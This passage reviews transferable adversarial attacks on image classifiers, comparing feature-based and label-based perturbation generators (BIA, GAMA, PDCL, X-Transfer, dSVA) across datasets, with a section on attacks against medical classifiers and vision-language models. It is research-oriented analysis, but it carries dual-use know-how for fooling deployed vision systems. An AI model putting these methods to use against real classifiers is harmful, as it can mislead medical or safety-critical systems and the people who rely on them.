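*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* presents dSVA, an attack that uses two self-supervised transformers. DINO learns to match its outputs for different views of the same picture, and a masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. Earlier research had found that training like DINO's favours overall shape and training like MAE's favours local texture, so dSVA's designers expected the two to complement each other. Both networks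 were trained on ImageNet, so dSVA broadens the training methods but not the data.

A transformer divides a picture into patches. In each layer, it computes a query and a key for every patch, and compares queries with keys to decide how much attention each patch should pay to the others. dSVA takes the keys from DINO and the queries from MAE, both from the second-last layer, because these transferred best. Let F(x) be these features for picture x, and S the average attention that the network's summary token pays to each patch. For each network the generator minimises

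L = cos(S·F(x), S·F(x′)),

which is BIA's cosine loss with the transformer's own attention as the weights. The total loss is half the loss for DINO plus half the loss for MAE. (The published formula also multiplies S by 100, which doesn't affect the cosine.)

The next table gives average fooling rates on classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, grouped by the victim's architecture, at a budget of 10. The dSVA row is for the version without attention weights, which did slightly better overall at the default settings. The other two rows are for BIA generators.

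| Attack | ResNet-50 | SENet-154 | SE-ResNet-101 | All nine victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIA, VGG-19 | 71.9% | 47.0% | 39.3% | 52.7% |
| BIA, DenseNet-169 | 90.4% | 59.1% | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| dSVA, DINO and MAE | 64.4% | 79.1% | 67.1% | 70.2% |

Overall, dSVA leads the older attack by only 2 points when the latter uses DenseNet-169. dSVA is much stronger on two of the architectures but much weaker on ResNet-50. Combining DINO and MAE clearly helped, as DINO alone averaged 57.4% and MAE alone 39.7% under the same settings.

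The older VGG-19 generator beat dSVA on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It fooled the CIFAR-10 victim on 39.0% of pictures and the CIFAR-100 victim on 68.3%, while dSVA's best versions reached 26.9% and 55.5%. Those victims have designs similar to VGG's, and this similarity probably helped more than dSVA's richer description of the picture. On house numbers and STL-10, dSVA's best versions led by 2 percentage points or less, and every attack fooled fewer than 13% of the pictures.

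dSVA's results on ImageNet victims are also weaker evidence for avoiding labels than they first appear. Its fooling rate averaged 79.5% across twelve architectures, but only 65.1% with DINO alone and 66.4% with MAE alone. It did worse still with a transformer trained on labels, so self-supervision does seem to help a loss based on features. But the relativistic generator of 2019, whose loss is based on final scores, averaged 75.6% with a labelled transformer as its surrogate, more than dSVA achieved with either self-supervised model alone. The tables for other datasets don't include the relativistic generator with a labelled transformer, which would have been a useful test.

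dSVA's designers propose using DINOv2, a successor to DINO trained on far more pictures. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) offers some indirect evidence, from attacks on detectors of AI-generated images built on frozen, general-purpose networks. Attacks made with other networks succeeded against DINOv2 detectors only 8% to 10% of the time, but attacks made with DINOv2 did transfer to more vulnerable networks. A model can therefore be a useful surrogate even if it is hard to attack as a victim.

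### Guidance from captions

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained on about 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training brings a picture's embedding close to that of its caption. An attacker can download CLIP and use what it has learned without collecting any of that data.

Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022), in *GAMA*, were the first to train a perturbation generator this way. They were interested in scenes with several objects, so their surrogates came from Pascal VOC and MS-COCO, where a picture can have more than one label. Before training, they write captions such as "a photo depicts cat and dog" for pairs of classes that occur together, and compute CLIP's embedding of each. For every training picture, they draw some captions at random and keep the one least like the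 picture. The generator then has to

- make the surrogate's features for the clean and perturbed pictures differ, using the cosine loss and a second term that applies until they are a set distance apart,
- move the perturbed features away from CLIP's embedding of the clean picture, and
- move them towards the embedding of the unsuitable caption.

The last two aims have a difficulty, because the perturbed features come from the surrogate and the embeddings come from CLIP. Aich and colleagues choose a layer with 512 outputs so that the features and embeddings have equal length, but nothing makes the fortieth number in one correspond to the fortieth in the other. The perturbed picture also never passes through CLIP. Moving the surrogate's features towards the embedding of "car and bicycle" therefore doesn't make the picture look more like a car and a bicycle to either network.

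The method nevertheless improved transfer in most tests. With surrogates and training pictures from Pascal VOC, Aich and colleagues attacked eleven classifiers of small pictures, birds, cars and aircraft, whose clean accuracy averaged 89.6%. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, GAMA lowered this to 56.6%, compared with 66.0% for the best older generator. With DenseNet-169, the figures were 59.6% and 64.6%. On ImageNet victims, GAMA's lead was 10 to 16 points. But with VGG-19 trained on MS-COCO, the feature-separation generator did better, lowering ImageNet accuracy to 17.1%, compared with 19.8% for GAMA.

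The attacker's own data still mattered despite CLIP's broad training. On the bird, car and aircraft classifiers alone, GAMA with VGG-19 and Pascal VOC left an average accuracy of 60.4%. Zhang and colleagues' plain generator, trained on ImageNet without CLIP, left 58.7%.

### Passing the perturbed picture through CLIP

In *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), who also developed the frequency-based attack, criticise GAMA for mixing incompatible features. Their new method, PDCL, keeps the two networks separate and passes the perturbed image through both.

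PDCL first improves the wording of the captions. It replaces "a photo of a" with 16 artificial words before each class name. Each artificial word is a list of 512 numbers, which Yang and colleagues adjust to maximize CLIP's accuracy on a small set of ImageNet pictures. This raised CLIP's accuracy from 66.7% to 71.9% on ImageNet and from 46.1% to 46.3% on sketches of the same classes.

The generator then trains on ImageNet. Let φ′ be CLIP's embedding of the perturbed picture, τ its embedding of the true class's caption, and τ′ that of the least suitable caption among 16 drawn at random. The generator minimises

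cos(f(x′), f(x)) + ‖φ′ − τ′‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖φ′ − τ‖)².

The first term is the usual cosine loss on the surrogate's middle layer. The second pulls the perturbed image towards the wrong caption, and the third pushes it away from the right caption until the image and that caption are a distance of 1 apart. All three embeddings have length 1, so that distance means an angle of 60 degrees.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers at a budget of 10, and retrained the older attacks on ImageNet for comparison. The classifiers averaged 90.8% accuracy on clean pictures, and the table gives their average accuracy after the attack.

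| Attack | VGG-16 surrogate | DenseNet-169 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic generator | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| Feature separation | 49.9% | 27.7% |
| BIA | 51.1% | 29.2% |
| GAMA | 48.6% | 27.5% |
| PDCL | 43.9% | 20.3% |

PDCL's advantage of 7 to 9 points over BIA is larger than chance would explain, since three training runs with VGG-16 gave results within a point of one another. But replacing VGG-16 with DenseNet-169 lowered accuracy by more than 20 points for every feature-based attack, without requiring more data. The VGG-16 comparison also omits BIA with attention, which left accuracy about 3 points lower than PDCL did in Zhang and colleagues' own tests.

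It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from text, because PDCL also passes the perturbed image through CLIP. This gives it a second surrogate, and two surrogates often transfer better than one. Yang and colleagues didn't test CLIP's image encoder on its own, but they found that the captions mattered. With "a photo of a" in front of the class name, the VGG-16 attack left an accuracy of 46.7%, about 3 points higher than with the artificial words. Other ordinary phrases gave between 46.1% and 47.8%.

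PDCL takes about 33 hours to train, compared with 12 for BIA, and it needs the true labels of its training images. It was only slightly more effective than BIA against ImageNet transformers, even though CLIP's image encoder is also a transformer. ViT-B/16's accuracy was 67.1% under BIA and 65.5% under PDCL.

### Up to 64 surrogates

*X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used the broadest source, computing a single universal pattern from as many as 64 CLIP models with different architectures and training data. The pattern minimises the cosine similarity between each model's embeddings of the clean and perturbed pictures, averaged over the models in use.

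Running 64 models at every step would be expensive, so the attack uses only 16 of them at a time. It chooses the models with the highest values of

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where Rᵢ is a running average of model i's cosine, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has chosen it, and n is the total number of choices so far. The first term favours models that the pattern doesn't yet fool, and the second favours models that the attack has rarely tried.

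The victims were nine other CLIP models. These classify a picture by comparing it with captions for the possible classes, so one model can handle any dataset without retraining. The next table gives the share of clean accuracy lost at a budget of 12, averaged over the victims.

| Surrogates available | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Cars | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | 31.2% | 26.3% | 48.4% |
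| 16 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 52.1% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 86.9% | 62.8% | 60.0% | 73.6% |
| 64 | 87.6% | 63.4% | 64.6% | 75.6% |

This is the clearest evidence that more surrogates help, because the loss stays the same throughout. Most of the gain came with the first 16, and going from 32 to 64 added only 2 points. The variety of surrogates mattered much more than how they were chosen. With 16 available, choosing at random averaged 66.9%, only 2.3 points below choosing by the formula. Huang and colleagues attribute the attack's success mainly to the quantity Rᵢ, but random choice already provided most of the improvement over a single model.

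Using a variety of surrogates also seems to have mattered more than using CLIP. Meta-UAP, an older pattern made with several surrogates for ordinary image classifiers, reached 50.8% on the same victims, slightly more than the pattern from one CLIP model.

The results are less informative about cross-dataset transfer as defined here, because the victims never trained specifically on the eight datasets that supply the test pictures. Both surrogates and victims learned to match pictures with captions from very large collections. Attacking a bird classifier trained only on birds would be a different kind of test. The pattern did carry over to other tasks. On MS-COCO, it reduced the quality score of captions written by BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures, by 64.1%, compared with 18.9% for the pattern from a single surrogate. For MiniGPT-4's answers to questions about photographs from the VizWiz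 dataset, the reduction was only 4.0%.

Huang and colleagues found that the choice of pictures for computing the pattern made little difference, but the surrogates' training data affected the pattern. Many of the patterns look to a person like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, and those from CLIP models trained on satellite and aerial pictures resemble such pictures. As the number of surrogates grows, the patterns become clearer and the success rate rises. However, the CLIP models don't recognise the buildings, and match some of the patterns to unrelated things such as cheese.

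## Which objective transfers better from ImageNet to other datasets

If a loss on the surrogate's final scores ties a generator to ImageNet's classes, a loss on a middle layer should help most against victim models with other classes. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a design that several later papers reuse, so their tables contain most of the direct evidence.

### The test

Each generator was trained on ImageNet against a single ImageNet surrogate, then applied unchanged, with a perturbation budget of 10, to test pictures from seven other datasets. A generator's output is the same size as its input, so one trained on pictures 224 pixels wide can alter pictures of any size listed below.

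| Victim's dataset | Pictures | Width in pixels | Classes | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects | 32 | 10 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Everyday objects | 32 | 100 | 10,000 |
| STL-10 | Everyday objects | 96 | 10 | 8,000 |
| SVHN | House numbers | 32 | 10 | 26,032 |
| CUB-200-2011 | Birds | 448 | 200 | 5,740 |
| Stanford Cars | Cars | 448 | 196 | 8,041 |
| FGVC Aircraft | Aircraft | 448 | 100 | 3,333 |

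Zhang and colleagues call the first four datasets coarse-grained and the last three fine-grained. Each coarse-grained dataset has one victim model, while each fine-grained dataset has three, built on ResNet-50, SENet-154 and SE-ResNet-101. The measure is accuracy after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

The table gives average accuracy for each surrogate under the fooling-gap generator and under the plain feature generator, which is BIA without attention or random normalisation.

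| Surrogate | Fine-grained: fooling gap | Fine-grained: features | Coarse: fooling gap | Coarse: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.8% | 90.8% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| VGG-16 | 69.9% | 51.1% | 66.0% | 59.9% |
| VGG-19 | 63.6% | 58.7% | 74.3% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 57.4% | 47.1% | 65.9% | 64.6% |
| DenseNet-169 | 61.9% | 29.2% | 65.1% | 66.7% |

The feature generator wins seven of the eight comparisons, by 1 to 33 points. Its largest lead is with DenseNet-169 on the fine-grained datasets (29.23% against 61.91%), and its only loss is with the same model on the coarse datasets (66.73% against 65.14%).

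### Birds, cars and aircraft

The feature generator is stronger in 31 of the 36 fine-grained pairings of four surrogates with nine victims. It trails by the most on the ResNet-50 car classifier, whose clean accuracy is 94.4%, when VGG-19 is the surrogate. There, the fooling-gap generator lowered accuracy to 58.5% and the feature generator lowered it to 66.3%. With attention, one of BIA's two optional additions, the feature generator lowered accuracy to 35.3%, outperforming the fooling-gap generator.

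The feature generator's lead depends heavily on the victim's architecture, and three of the five cases where it does worse than the fooling-gap generator are on SENet-154. Averaged over the surrogates and the three datasets, the feature generator reduces the accuracy of ResNet-50 victims to 35.0%, compared with 60.9% for the fooling-gap generator. The figures are 50.0% and 61.4% on SENet-154, and 54.5% and 67.3% on SE-ResNet-101. All three architectures have a clean accuracy of about 91%. The lead is 26 points on ResNet-50 and less than half that on the other two. With only the VGG surrogates, the lead on SENet-154 shrinks to 2.5 points.

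SENet-154 and SE-ResNet-101 both contain blocks that scale each channel up or down based on the whole image. Feature attacks tend to disturb a few channels strongly, so these blocks may dampen the disturbance, though the experiments don't test that explanation. Whatever the cause, three of the nine victims account for about half of the lead, which the average over all nine doesn't show.

The choice of surrogate matters about as much as the objective, but mainly for the feature generator. Replacing VGG-16 with DenseNet-169 improved the feature attack by 22 points and the fooling-gap attack by only 8. Adding more surrogates did not improve on the best one. On the three SENet-154 victims, the feature generator reduced average accuracy from 90.8% to 61.1% when trained against VGG-16, 37.5% when trained against all four surrogates together, and 33.9% when trained against DenseNet-169 alone.

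Among attacks that optimise each picture separately, the feature attack also transferred better than the label attack. Averaged over the four surrogates, self-supervised perturbation, which distorts middle-layer features, lowered the fine-grained classifiers' accuracy from 90.8% to 62.3%. The diverse-inputs attack, which works on labels, lowered it to 69.1%. Self-supervised perturbation was also slightly stronger than the fooling-gap generator, which lowered accuracy to 63.2%.

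Yang and colleagues' averages for these two generators with DenseNet-169 agree to the second decimal place. Fresh training runs would be unlikely to match so closely, so these count as one measurement. Their 27.67% for feature separation adds information because it shows that two different feature losses reached nearly the same result with this surrogate.

### Differences between the target datasets

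Averaging over the four surrogates shows how much the result depends on what the victim classifies.

| Victim's dataset | Clean accuracy | Fooling gap | Features | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 92.1% | 60.1% | 40.4% | 19.7 |
| Cars | 93.6% | 70.0% | 54.1% | 15.8 |
| Birds | 86.9% | 59.6% | 45.0% | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 39.6% | 29.5% | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 70.6% | 63.2% | 7.4 |
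| SVHN | 96.0% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 1.7 |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 1.0 |

Neither objective works well on SVHN or STL-10. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, the strongest attack on SVHN (the feature generator with random normalisation and DenseNet-169) left accuracy at 81.54%. No attack in that comparison reduced accuracy on STL-10 below 67.5%, which is only 10 points under its clean accuracy.

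The subject of the pictures doesn't explain this. House numbers look nothing like most ImageNet photographs, but CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both show everyday objects, and the feature attack reduced the CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy four times as much as the STL-10 victim's.

Some victims are easier to disturb than others. A plain per-image attack on labels, which transfers poorly, gives a rough idea of how fragile each one is. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it lowered the victim's accuracy by 26 points on CIFAR-100, 14 on CIFAR-10, 3 on STL-10 and 1 on SVHN. The generators' damage follows the same order. Random noise would be a better measure of fragility, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include it, so part of the 45-point loss on CIFAR-100 may have little to do with either objective.

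According to the theory behind feature attacks, the feature generator should have its greatest advantage where the victim's classes differ most from ImageNet's, but it has almost none on house numbers. A middle-layer loss can help only if the victim responds to similar features. The fine-grained victims may do so partly because of ImageNet pretraining. The small pictures also have less texture to disturb.

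The DenseNet-169 exception looks similar. The fooling-gap generator was ahead by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10, 4.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 on STL-10, while the feature generator was ahead by 2.6 on SVHN. Random normalisation alone reversed the overall result, lowering the feature generator's average from 66.7% to 62.9%, compared with 65.1% for the fooling gap. DenseNet-169 is a very good surrogate for middle-layer attacks on bird, car and aircraft classifiers but a mediocre one for attacks on small images.

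Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a bird classifier as the surrogate allows the same comparison. For the fine-grained datasets, they averaged the results across the SENet-154 and SE-ResNet-101 victim models.

| Victim's dataset | Clean accuracy | Fooling gap | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 86.7% | 64.3% | 40.4% |
| Aircraft | 92.0% | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet | 74.2% | 51.0% | 44.2% |
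| Cars | 93.2% | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 83.6% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 70.5% | 71.4% |

The feature generator keeps a clear lead on ImageNet and on photographs of birds, aircraft and cars. On the coarse datasets, the two objectives are within a point of each other. This difference between the two groups of victims therefore doesn't depend on starting from ImageNet.

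### Strength on the surrogate

An attacker without access to the victim might choose the generator that does best on the surrogate. That would often be the wrong choice.

| Surrogate | Tested on | Clean accuracy | Fooling gap | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 itself | 70.1% | 0.40% | 1.55% |
| VGG-16 | Six other ImageNet classifiers | 74.8% | 37.3% | 28.7% |
| VGG-16 | Nine fine-grained classifiers | 90.8% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
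| DenseNet-169 | DenseNet-169 itself | 75.8% | 0.63% | 6.45% |
| DenseNet-169 | Six other ImageNet classifiers | 73.9% | 14.4% | 13.0% |
| DenseNet-169 | Nine fine-grained classifiers | 90.8% | 61.9% | 29.2% |

On VGG-16, both generators leave so little accuracy that the difference hardly matters. On DenseNet-169, the feature generator leaves ten times as much accuracy as the fooling-gap generator, but it does more than twice as well on accuracy against the fine-grained victims. This is consistent with the fooling-gap generator overfitting to the surrogate's class scores.

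Results on other ImageNet classifiers are not much better at predicting how well an attack transfers to other datasets. With DenseNet-169, the two objectives perform almost equally on these classifiers but differ by 33 points on birds, cars and aircraft. Yang and colleagues' figures show a clearer mismatch. Feature separation was the weakest of their three attacks on ImageNet, leaving the victim models with an accuracy of 30.74%, compared with 28.15% for the fooling-gap generator and 27.66% for BIA, but it beat the fooling gap by 34 points on the fine-grained datasets.

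### Rankings within ImageNet

Tests within ImageNet give conflicting results about which objective is stronger. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* compares the two generators at a budget of 10 on six convolutional networks and six other classifiers, five of them transformers. The table gives average fooling rates, so here a higher figure means a stronger attack.

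| Surrogate | Convolutional: fooling gap | Convolutional: features | Others: fooling gap | Others: features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 69.8% | 79.7% | 21.0% | 24.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 80.5% | 80.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% |
| DenseNet-169 | 85.9% | 83.9% | 42.8% | 25.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.7% | 34.5% | 66.5% | 17.8% |

The feature loss works well when the surrogate is VGG-19 but poorly when it is ViT-B/16, a transformer. With VGG-16 as the victim, for example, the fooling-gap generator trained against ViT-B/16 changed 92.75% of the labels, while BIA changed only 52.93%. The advantage of middle layers may therefore be specific to convolutional surrogates. It may also depend on choosing the right part of the transformer, since in the same experiments a layer's full output transferred less well than the queries or keys inside it. An attacker whose only surrogate is a transformer would still do better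 with the fooling-gap loss than with a straightforward copy of BIA.

The DenseNet-169 row is also surprising. With this surrogate, the feature generator had its largest lead in Zhang and colleagues' fine-grained tests, but here the fooling-gap generator leads by 17 points on transformers and similar architectures. Evidently, a generator that does better on unseen classes won't necessarily do better on unseen architectures.

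With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the objectives' results are closer. In *NAT*, the average fooling rates across the 41 ImageNet victims are 41.8% for the fooling gap, 42.9% for BIA and 46.1% for feature separation.

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark of transfer attacks that compares the fooling-gap generator with feature separation rather than with BIA. At a perturbation budget of 16, these two were the strongest of seven attacks that use generative models against ordinary convolutional networks. Their average success rates were 97.7% for the fooling gap and 99.2% for feature separation. The next best, dSVA, reached 84.5%.

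At that level, neither objective has much room to beat the other. On the benchmark's four transformers, however, feature separation led by 78.9% to 60.8%. Most of that lead came from PiT and Swin, where it was 25 points each, compared with 15 on ViT and 7 on Visformer.

These results conflict with the DenseNet-169 row above, but the budget, feature loss and victims all differ. They show that the fooling-gap objective is still competitive with newer generator methods when the victim is an ImageNet classifier. They don't measure transfer to datasets of birds or house numbers, because every victim shares ImageNet's classes.

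### A later test on birds, cars and aircraft

*NAT* repeated the fine-grained test in 2025 with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Average clean accuracy was 90.8%, and one attack attempt per image lowered it to the following levels.

| Generator | ResNet-50 | SENet-154 | SE-ResNet-101 | All nine victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling gap | 71.9% | 64.1% | 76.0% | 70.7% |
| BIA | 33.7% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.9% |
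| Feature separation | 24.1% | 59.9% | 66.1% | 50.1% |
| One channel | 30.2% | 40.7% | 51.9% | 40.9% |

Again, the two whole-layer feature generators beat the fooling gap by about 20 points, and most of the advantage comes from ResNet-50. On SENet-154 they lead by only 3 or 4 points. The single-channel generator does slightly worse than feature separation on ResNet-50 but much better on the other two architectures. This is the best evidence in these tests that the weakness on SENet-154 comes from particular feature attacks rather than from using middle layers in general.

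*NAT* also reports accuracies of 17.97% and 12.38%, but the attacker gets 10 attempts per picture for the first and 40 for the second. The 12.38% is therefore the share of pictures that the victim model classified correctly in all 40 versions.

Suppose each of two generators leaves 50 pictures out of 100 correctly classified. A second attempt gains nothing if these are the same 50, but if the two sets don't overlap, every picture is misclassified at least once, even though neither generator is any stronger. The multi-attempt figures measure how well a set of generators complement one another, and the older attacks had only one attempt each. A fair comparison would also give the fooling gap ten generators, perhaps trained with different surrogates. To benefit from later attempts, an attacker usually also has to learn which version worked, which comes close to querying the victim.

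The figures also depend on how *NAT* chose its channels. Accuracy after 40 attempts was 9.5% when ResNet-152 ranked them and 13.6% when DenseNet-121 did (the main results give 12.38% for DenseNet-121). Nakka and Alahi caution that all the fine-grained victim models derive from ResNet, which could favour a ranking made with another ResNet.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

Zhang and colleagues trained the fooling-gap generator themselves as a baseline for their own method. They had less reason than its developers to get the best results from it, so the baseline might have been weaker than it should be.

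The VGG-16 result holds despite this objection. *NAT* tested the generator that Naseer and colleagues released, and its average of 70.7% is within a point of the 69.9% that Zhang and colleagues obtained. Results on individual victim models differ by up to 8 points, which suggests that the two generators are separate. This check doesn't cover DenseNet-169, where the lead is largest. It also doesn't include an independent version of BIA, because *NAT* used the released generator for that attack too.

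Both methods trained for only one pass through ImageNet, or about 75,000 updates with 16 images each. One loss could need longer training than the other, but the fooling-gap generator had already reduced its surrogates' accuracy to well under 1%, so it had learned the task it was trained on. Longer training might have made it fool the surrogates more often without improving transfer.

A more awkward problem is that Zhang and colleagues compared layers on the same target datasets they used for the final results, which an attacker who knows nothing about the victim couldn't do. The fooling-gap loss always acts on the final scores, so it had no comparable setting to tune. But this advantage probably explains little of the lead, because feature separation does about as well on the fine-grained datasets, and its designers chose their layers without testing on birds, cars or aircraft.

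The two generators are also hard to compare because their losses differ in form as well as in the layer they use. A strict test would apply the same loss at both layers. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of layers comes closest to this, but it does not include the class scores.

The fooling-gap baseline also looks unstable, since its results differ widely between two almost identical surrogates, VGG-16 and VGG-19. It lowered the CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy from 93.8% to 66.41% when trained on VGG-16, but only to 81.60% when trained on VGG-19. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 32.4% and 51.5%, respectively. The feature generator's results for the same two surrogates differ by less than one percentage point on each dataset.

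With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the feature generator leads the fooling-gap generator by 14 points on the coarse datasets. That lead is exaggerated if the fooling-gap generator came from an unlucky training run, but the run didn't fail generally, since this generator did better on birds, cars and aircraft than the fooling-gap generator trained with VGG-16.

Repeated runs of both methods would show whether the small differences are due to chance, but Zhang and colleagues repeated only their own methods. Five runs of plain BIA with VGG-16 had a standard deviation of 0.24 points on CIFAR-10. On the SENet-154 aircraft classifier, the standard deviation was 1.86 points, with accuracies from 57.4% to 62.0%. The fooling-gap generator's single result there was 58.3%, so its apparent lead over BIA's published 60.3% could easily be chance. The small leads on STL-10 and SVHN could also be chance. Chance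 is much less likely to explain a gap of 33 points across nine victim models, even if the baseline varies several times as much as BIA.

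## Whether transfer depends on shared ImageNet pretraining

An attack built on an ImageNet surrogate might fool a bird classifier because both networks learned features that almost any vision model learns. It might also work because the bird classifier was pretrained on ImageNet and kept some of the features it learned there. Training the classifier from scratch would prevent only the second kind of transfer.

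### The chest X-ray surrogate

In the hardest test in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, the attacker has no ImageNet classifier or images, which seems at first to rule out shared pretraining as the cause of transfer. The surrogate is CheXNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Naseer and colleagues trained generators against it on about 10,000 X-rays, on paintings or on comics, then used them to perturb ImageNet photographs. The table gives fooling rates on three ImageNet classifiers, with random noise at the same perturbation budget for comparison.

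| Budget | Victim | Random noise | X-rays | Paintings | Comics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | VGG-19 | 23.59% | 40.81% | 47.12% | 48.47% |
| 10 | ResNet-50 | 18.06% | 22.00% | 31.52% | 33.69% |
| 10 | DenseNet-121 | 17.05% | 20.53% | 29.00% | 31.81% |
| 32 | VGG-19 | 61.07% | 88.12% | 87.08% | 87.90% |
| 32 | ResNet-50 | 47.21% | 62.17% | 69.05% | 71.91% |
| 32 | DenseNet-121 | 39.90% | 59.49% | 63.78% | 71.85% |

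At a budget of 10, the generator trained on X-rays changed ResNet-50's labels only 3.9 percentage points more often than noise did, and DenseNet-121's only 3.5 points more often. ResNet-50's accuracy on the photographs was also similar, at 70.74% under noise and 67.72% under the attack. Only VGG-19 was clearly vulnerable, with a gap of 17 points.

The paper's conclusion gives much higher success rates, of about 88% and 72%. These belong to a budget of 32, an eighth of the full range of pixel values and more than three times the usual limit. Noise alone changed 61% of VGG-19's labels at that budget, so the attack's own contribution to the 88% is about 27 points. (The conclusion names VGG-16, but the results are for VGG-19.)

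Naseer and colleagues point out that X-rays have little texture, which matters for deceiving ImageNet models, and that perturbations learned against CheXNet still transferred much better than noise. The claim about transfer is fair for the generators trained on paintings and comics. At a perturbation budget of 10, training the generator on comics instead of X-rays, with the same surrogate, raised the fooling rate on ResNet-50 by almost 12 points. It would be odd for a surrogate trained only on X-rays to help a generator learn from coloured drawings.

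### CheXNet's starting weights

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) started CheXNet, a DenseNet-121, with weights from a model pretrained on ImageNet, then trained the whole network on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays. They shrank the X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels and rescaled their brightness using the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet's images.

If the surrogate in the 2019 experiment was trained this way, it shared a dataset with every victim. The attacker would not have needed any ImageNet images, but the surrogate would already have learned from more than a million of them. The comics generator could then have succeeded because of ImageNet features that remained after the X-ray training. The same doubt applies to Nakka and Salzmann's "extreme" setting if they trained their chest X-ray surrogate the same way.

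Inherited weights may not fully explain the transfer. The victim DenseNet-121 has the same architecture as CheXNet and may have had much the same weights that CheXNet started from. If the attack transferred because of those weights, DenseNet-121 should have been the easiest to fool. At a budget of 10, it was the hardest of the three victims, with or without subtracting the effect of noise. This is weak evidence, because training on X-rays changed CheXNet's weights, probably most near the output, where the fooling-gap loss acts. Training the generator against CheXNet's middle layers might have exploited more of what the two networks still shared.

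The experiment therefore shows that an attacker needs neither ImageNet images nor a network that currently classifies ImageNet. It can't show that a network never trained on ImageNet would have worked as well.

### Classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft

A similar problem affects the main test of which objective transfers better. For birds, cars and aircraft, Zhang and colleagues attacked nine victim models, which used three standard ImageNet architectures and were trained with DCL, a method for distinguishing closely related categories. These victims very probably started with ImageNet weights, because engineers rarely train such large networks from scratch on collections as small as those of bird or aircraft photographs. The victims for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN came from a public collection of small-image models, a type that engineers usually train from scratch.

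If that is right, most of the victims on which the feature generator worked well were pretrained on ImageNet, and the two on which it hardly worked, for STL-10 and SVHN, were not. But the two groups also differ in image size, architecture and how fine the categories are, and any of these might explain the difference. The CIFAR-100 victim, which lost 45 points on average, is the main exception to the pattern, though random noise might have caused part of that loss.

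Pretraining could also explain why attacks on middle layers have such a large lead on birds, cars and aircraft. Adapting an ImageNet network to birds requires replacing its last layer, because the classes are different, but the earlier layers stay and may change only a little. A generator trained to disrupt middle-layer features could therefore still disrupt many of them, while one trained on ImageNet's class scores would be targeting a layer that has been replaced. On this account, the feature objective is better at exploiting features kept from pretraining. Its lead would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence of features that all vision models share.

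Shared pretraining could also partly explain why Zhang and colleagues obtained similar attention maps from an ImageNet VGG-16 and a car classifier. They called the car classifier a "completely different target model", and its architecture, ResNet-50, does differ, but it may have begun as an ImageNet network too.

### Medical classifiers with and without pretraining

In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) deliberately varied pretraining to find out how it affects transfer. They used three medical tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, finding 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and detecting the spread of breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. They knew of no earlier work that had compared transfer between pretrained networks with transfer between randomly initialised ones.

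For each task, they trained four copies each of Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, two starting from ImageNet weights and two from random weights. All the copies for a task were trained on the same half of the images. They then used every kind of surrogate to attack every kind of victim, with one-step and 20-step attacks on each image. They kept the perturbation budget to about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale because larger changes became visible.

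They measured the victim's AUC. For a single disease, this is the chance that the classifier scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 0 means the classifier scores the healthy case higher in almost every pair. The table shows the results when the surrogate and victim had different architectures.

| Surrogate's start | Victim's start | Retina | Chest X-rays | Lymph nodes |
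|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Random | ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Shared pretraining had a large effect on transfer for retinal images. The attack reduced the victim's AUC from 0.94 to 0.24 when both the surrogate and victim were pretrained, and from 0.86 to 0.55 when neither was. Transfer was worse when only one was pretrained than when neither was, so it depended on whether the two networks matched in pretraining. When they also had the same architecture, the AUC fell to 0.00 for pretrained victims, compared with 0.44 for randomly initialized ones.

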